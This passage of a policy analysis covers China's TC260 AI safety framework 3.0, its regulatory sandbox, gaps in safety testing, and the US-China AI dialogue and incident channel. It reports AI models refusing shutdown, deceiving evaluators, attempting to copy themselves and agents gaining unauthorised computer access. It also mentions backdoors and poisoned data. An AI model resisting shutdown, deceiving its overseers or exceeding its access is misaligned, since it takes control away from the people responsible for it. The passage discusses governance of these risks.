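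TC260 also wrote about loss of control with more urgency in version 3.0. In 2025 it said that a sudden future leap in intelligence could not be ruled out. In the new preface, it describes self-improving AI as a trend that has already begun to appear, and says people should watch whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human foresight and control. According to OhmyNews, the new version also discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. These passages are the best support for Wang's reading, since TC260 kept the principle he praised and tied it to observed behaviour.

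In version 2.0, TC260 still calls innovative development the "first priority", as it did in 2024, and treats preventing risk as the starting point and goal of governance. One of the five new headings for governance measures is a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision with some relief from the usual rules. OhmyNews reports that the sandbox has entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which companies are exempt from liability. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV News that sandboxes give innovators room to make and correct mistakes (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* ["What Version 3.0 of the Framework Focuses On"], 2026).

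CCTV's report also shows that the safety assessment system of 2025 was still incomplete. Li said China had built an evaluation system combining companies' own assessments, checks by outside testers, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks would make companies less tempted to grade their own products' risk too low. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said in the same report that regular professional testing was urgently needed in three areas: contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. A year earlier, the only countermeasure Sheehan and Singer had found in version 2.0 for the dangers of open-source models was stronger assessment. Wang's comment suggests that much of this assessment did not yet exist in practice.

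Version 3.0 is no more binding than its predecessors. Wen told CCTV News that regulators can still measure companies against it when supervising them, and that companies that follow it may earn more trust from customers. This gives the framework some force without a law behind it, since a company that ignores it might have to explain itself to an official.

OhmyNews describes version 1.0 as a map, version 2.0 as its legend and version 3.0 as the practical manual. Geopolitechs had already called version 2.0 a manual. The drafters add practical detail each year, but commentators seem inclined to describe the newest version as the first to give practical guidance.

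### The dialogue with the United States

Eleven days after the release of version 3.0, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump finished a three-day summit in Washington. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. These agreements were part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs and trade.

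The Chinese statements were careful. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his preferred term, "super intelligence". Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, and said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording. Two days later, Guo Jiakun called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he described them as an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology.

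The American side named the specific dangers. Yeni Şafak reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he added in November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". All of this overlaps with the framework's entries on misuse and loss of control, which Chinese negotiators could use to prepare. China's agreement to the dialogue shows that its leaders will discuss AI risks with a rival, which the framework alone could not show, but it does not reveal which risks they consider most serious.

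OhmyNews expects China and the United States to come to the talks with different ideas of what makes AI dangerous. In its view, American politicians worry mainly about how powerful a model is, while China's list also includes threats to ideological security, regional gaps in access to AI, and US export controls. This contrast is a little overstated, since American officials also worry about foreign propaganda, but it does explain one difficulty in the talks. China has listed disruption of its chip supply as an AI safety risk since 2024, and the American government is unlikely to accept that as a subject for safety talks.

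An incident channel could avoid the dispute by covering only events that both sides would call dangerous. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests covering incidents with serious physical or economic effects, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both recent cases VOA mentions involved agents built on OpenAI's models, so China has an obvious interest in being warned. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, however, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

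Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. China already has part of such a system. Version 1.0 of the framework advised service providers to report safety incidents promptly, and since November 2025 binding CAC rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Those rules would probably cover an agent that broke into someone else's network, but they might not cover a model that tried and failed to copy itself during a test in its developer's laboratory. A legal duty to report that kind of event would place a burden on Chinese developers for the sake of human control, which the framework has so far only recommended.
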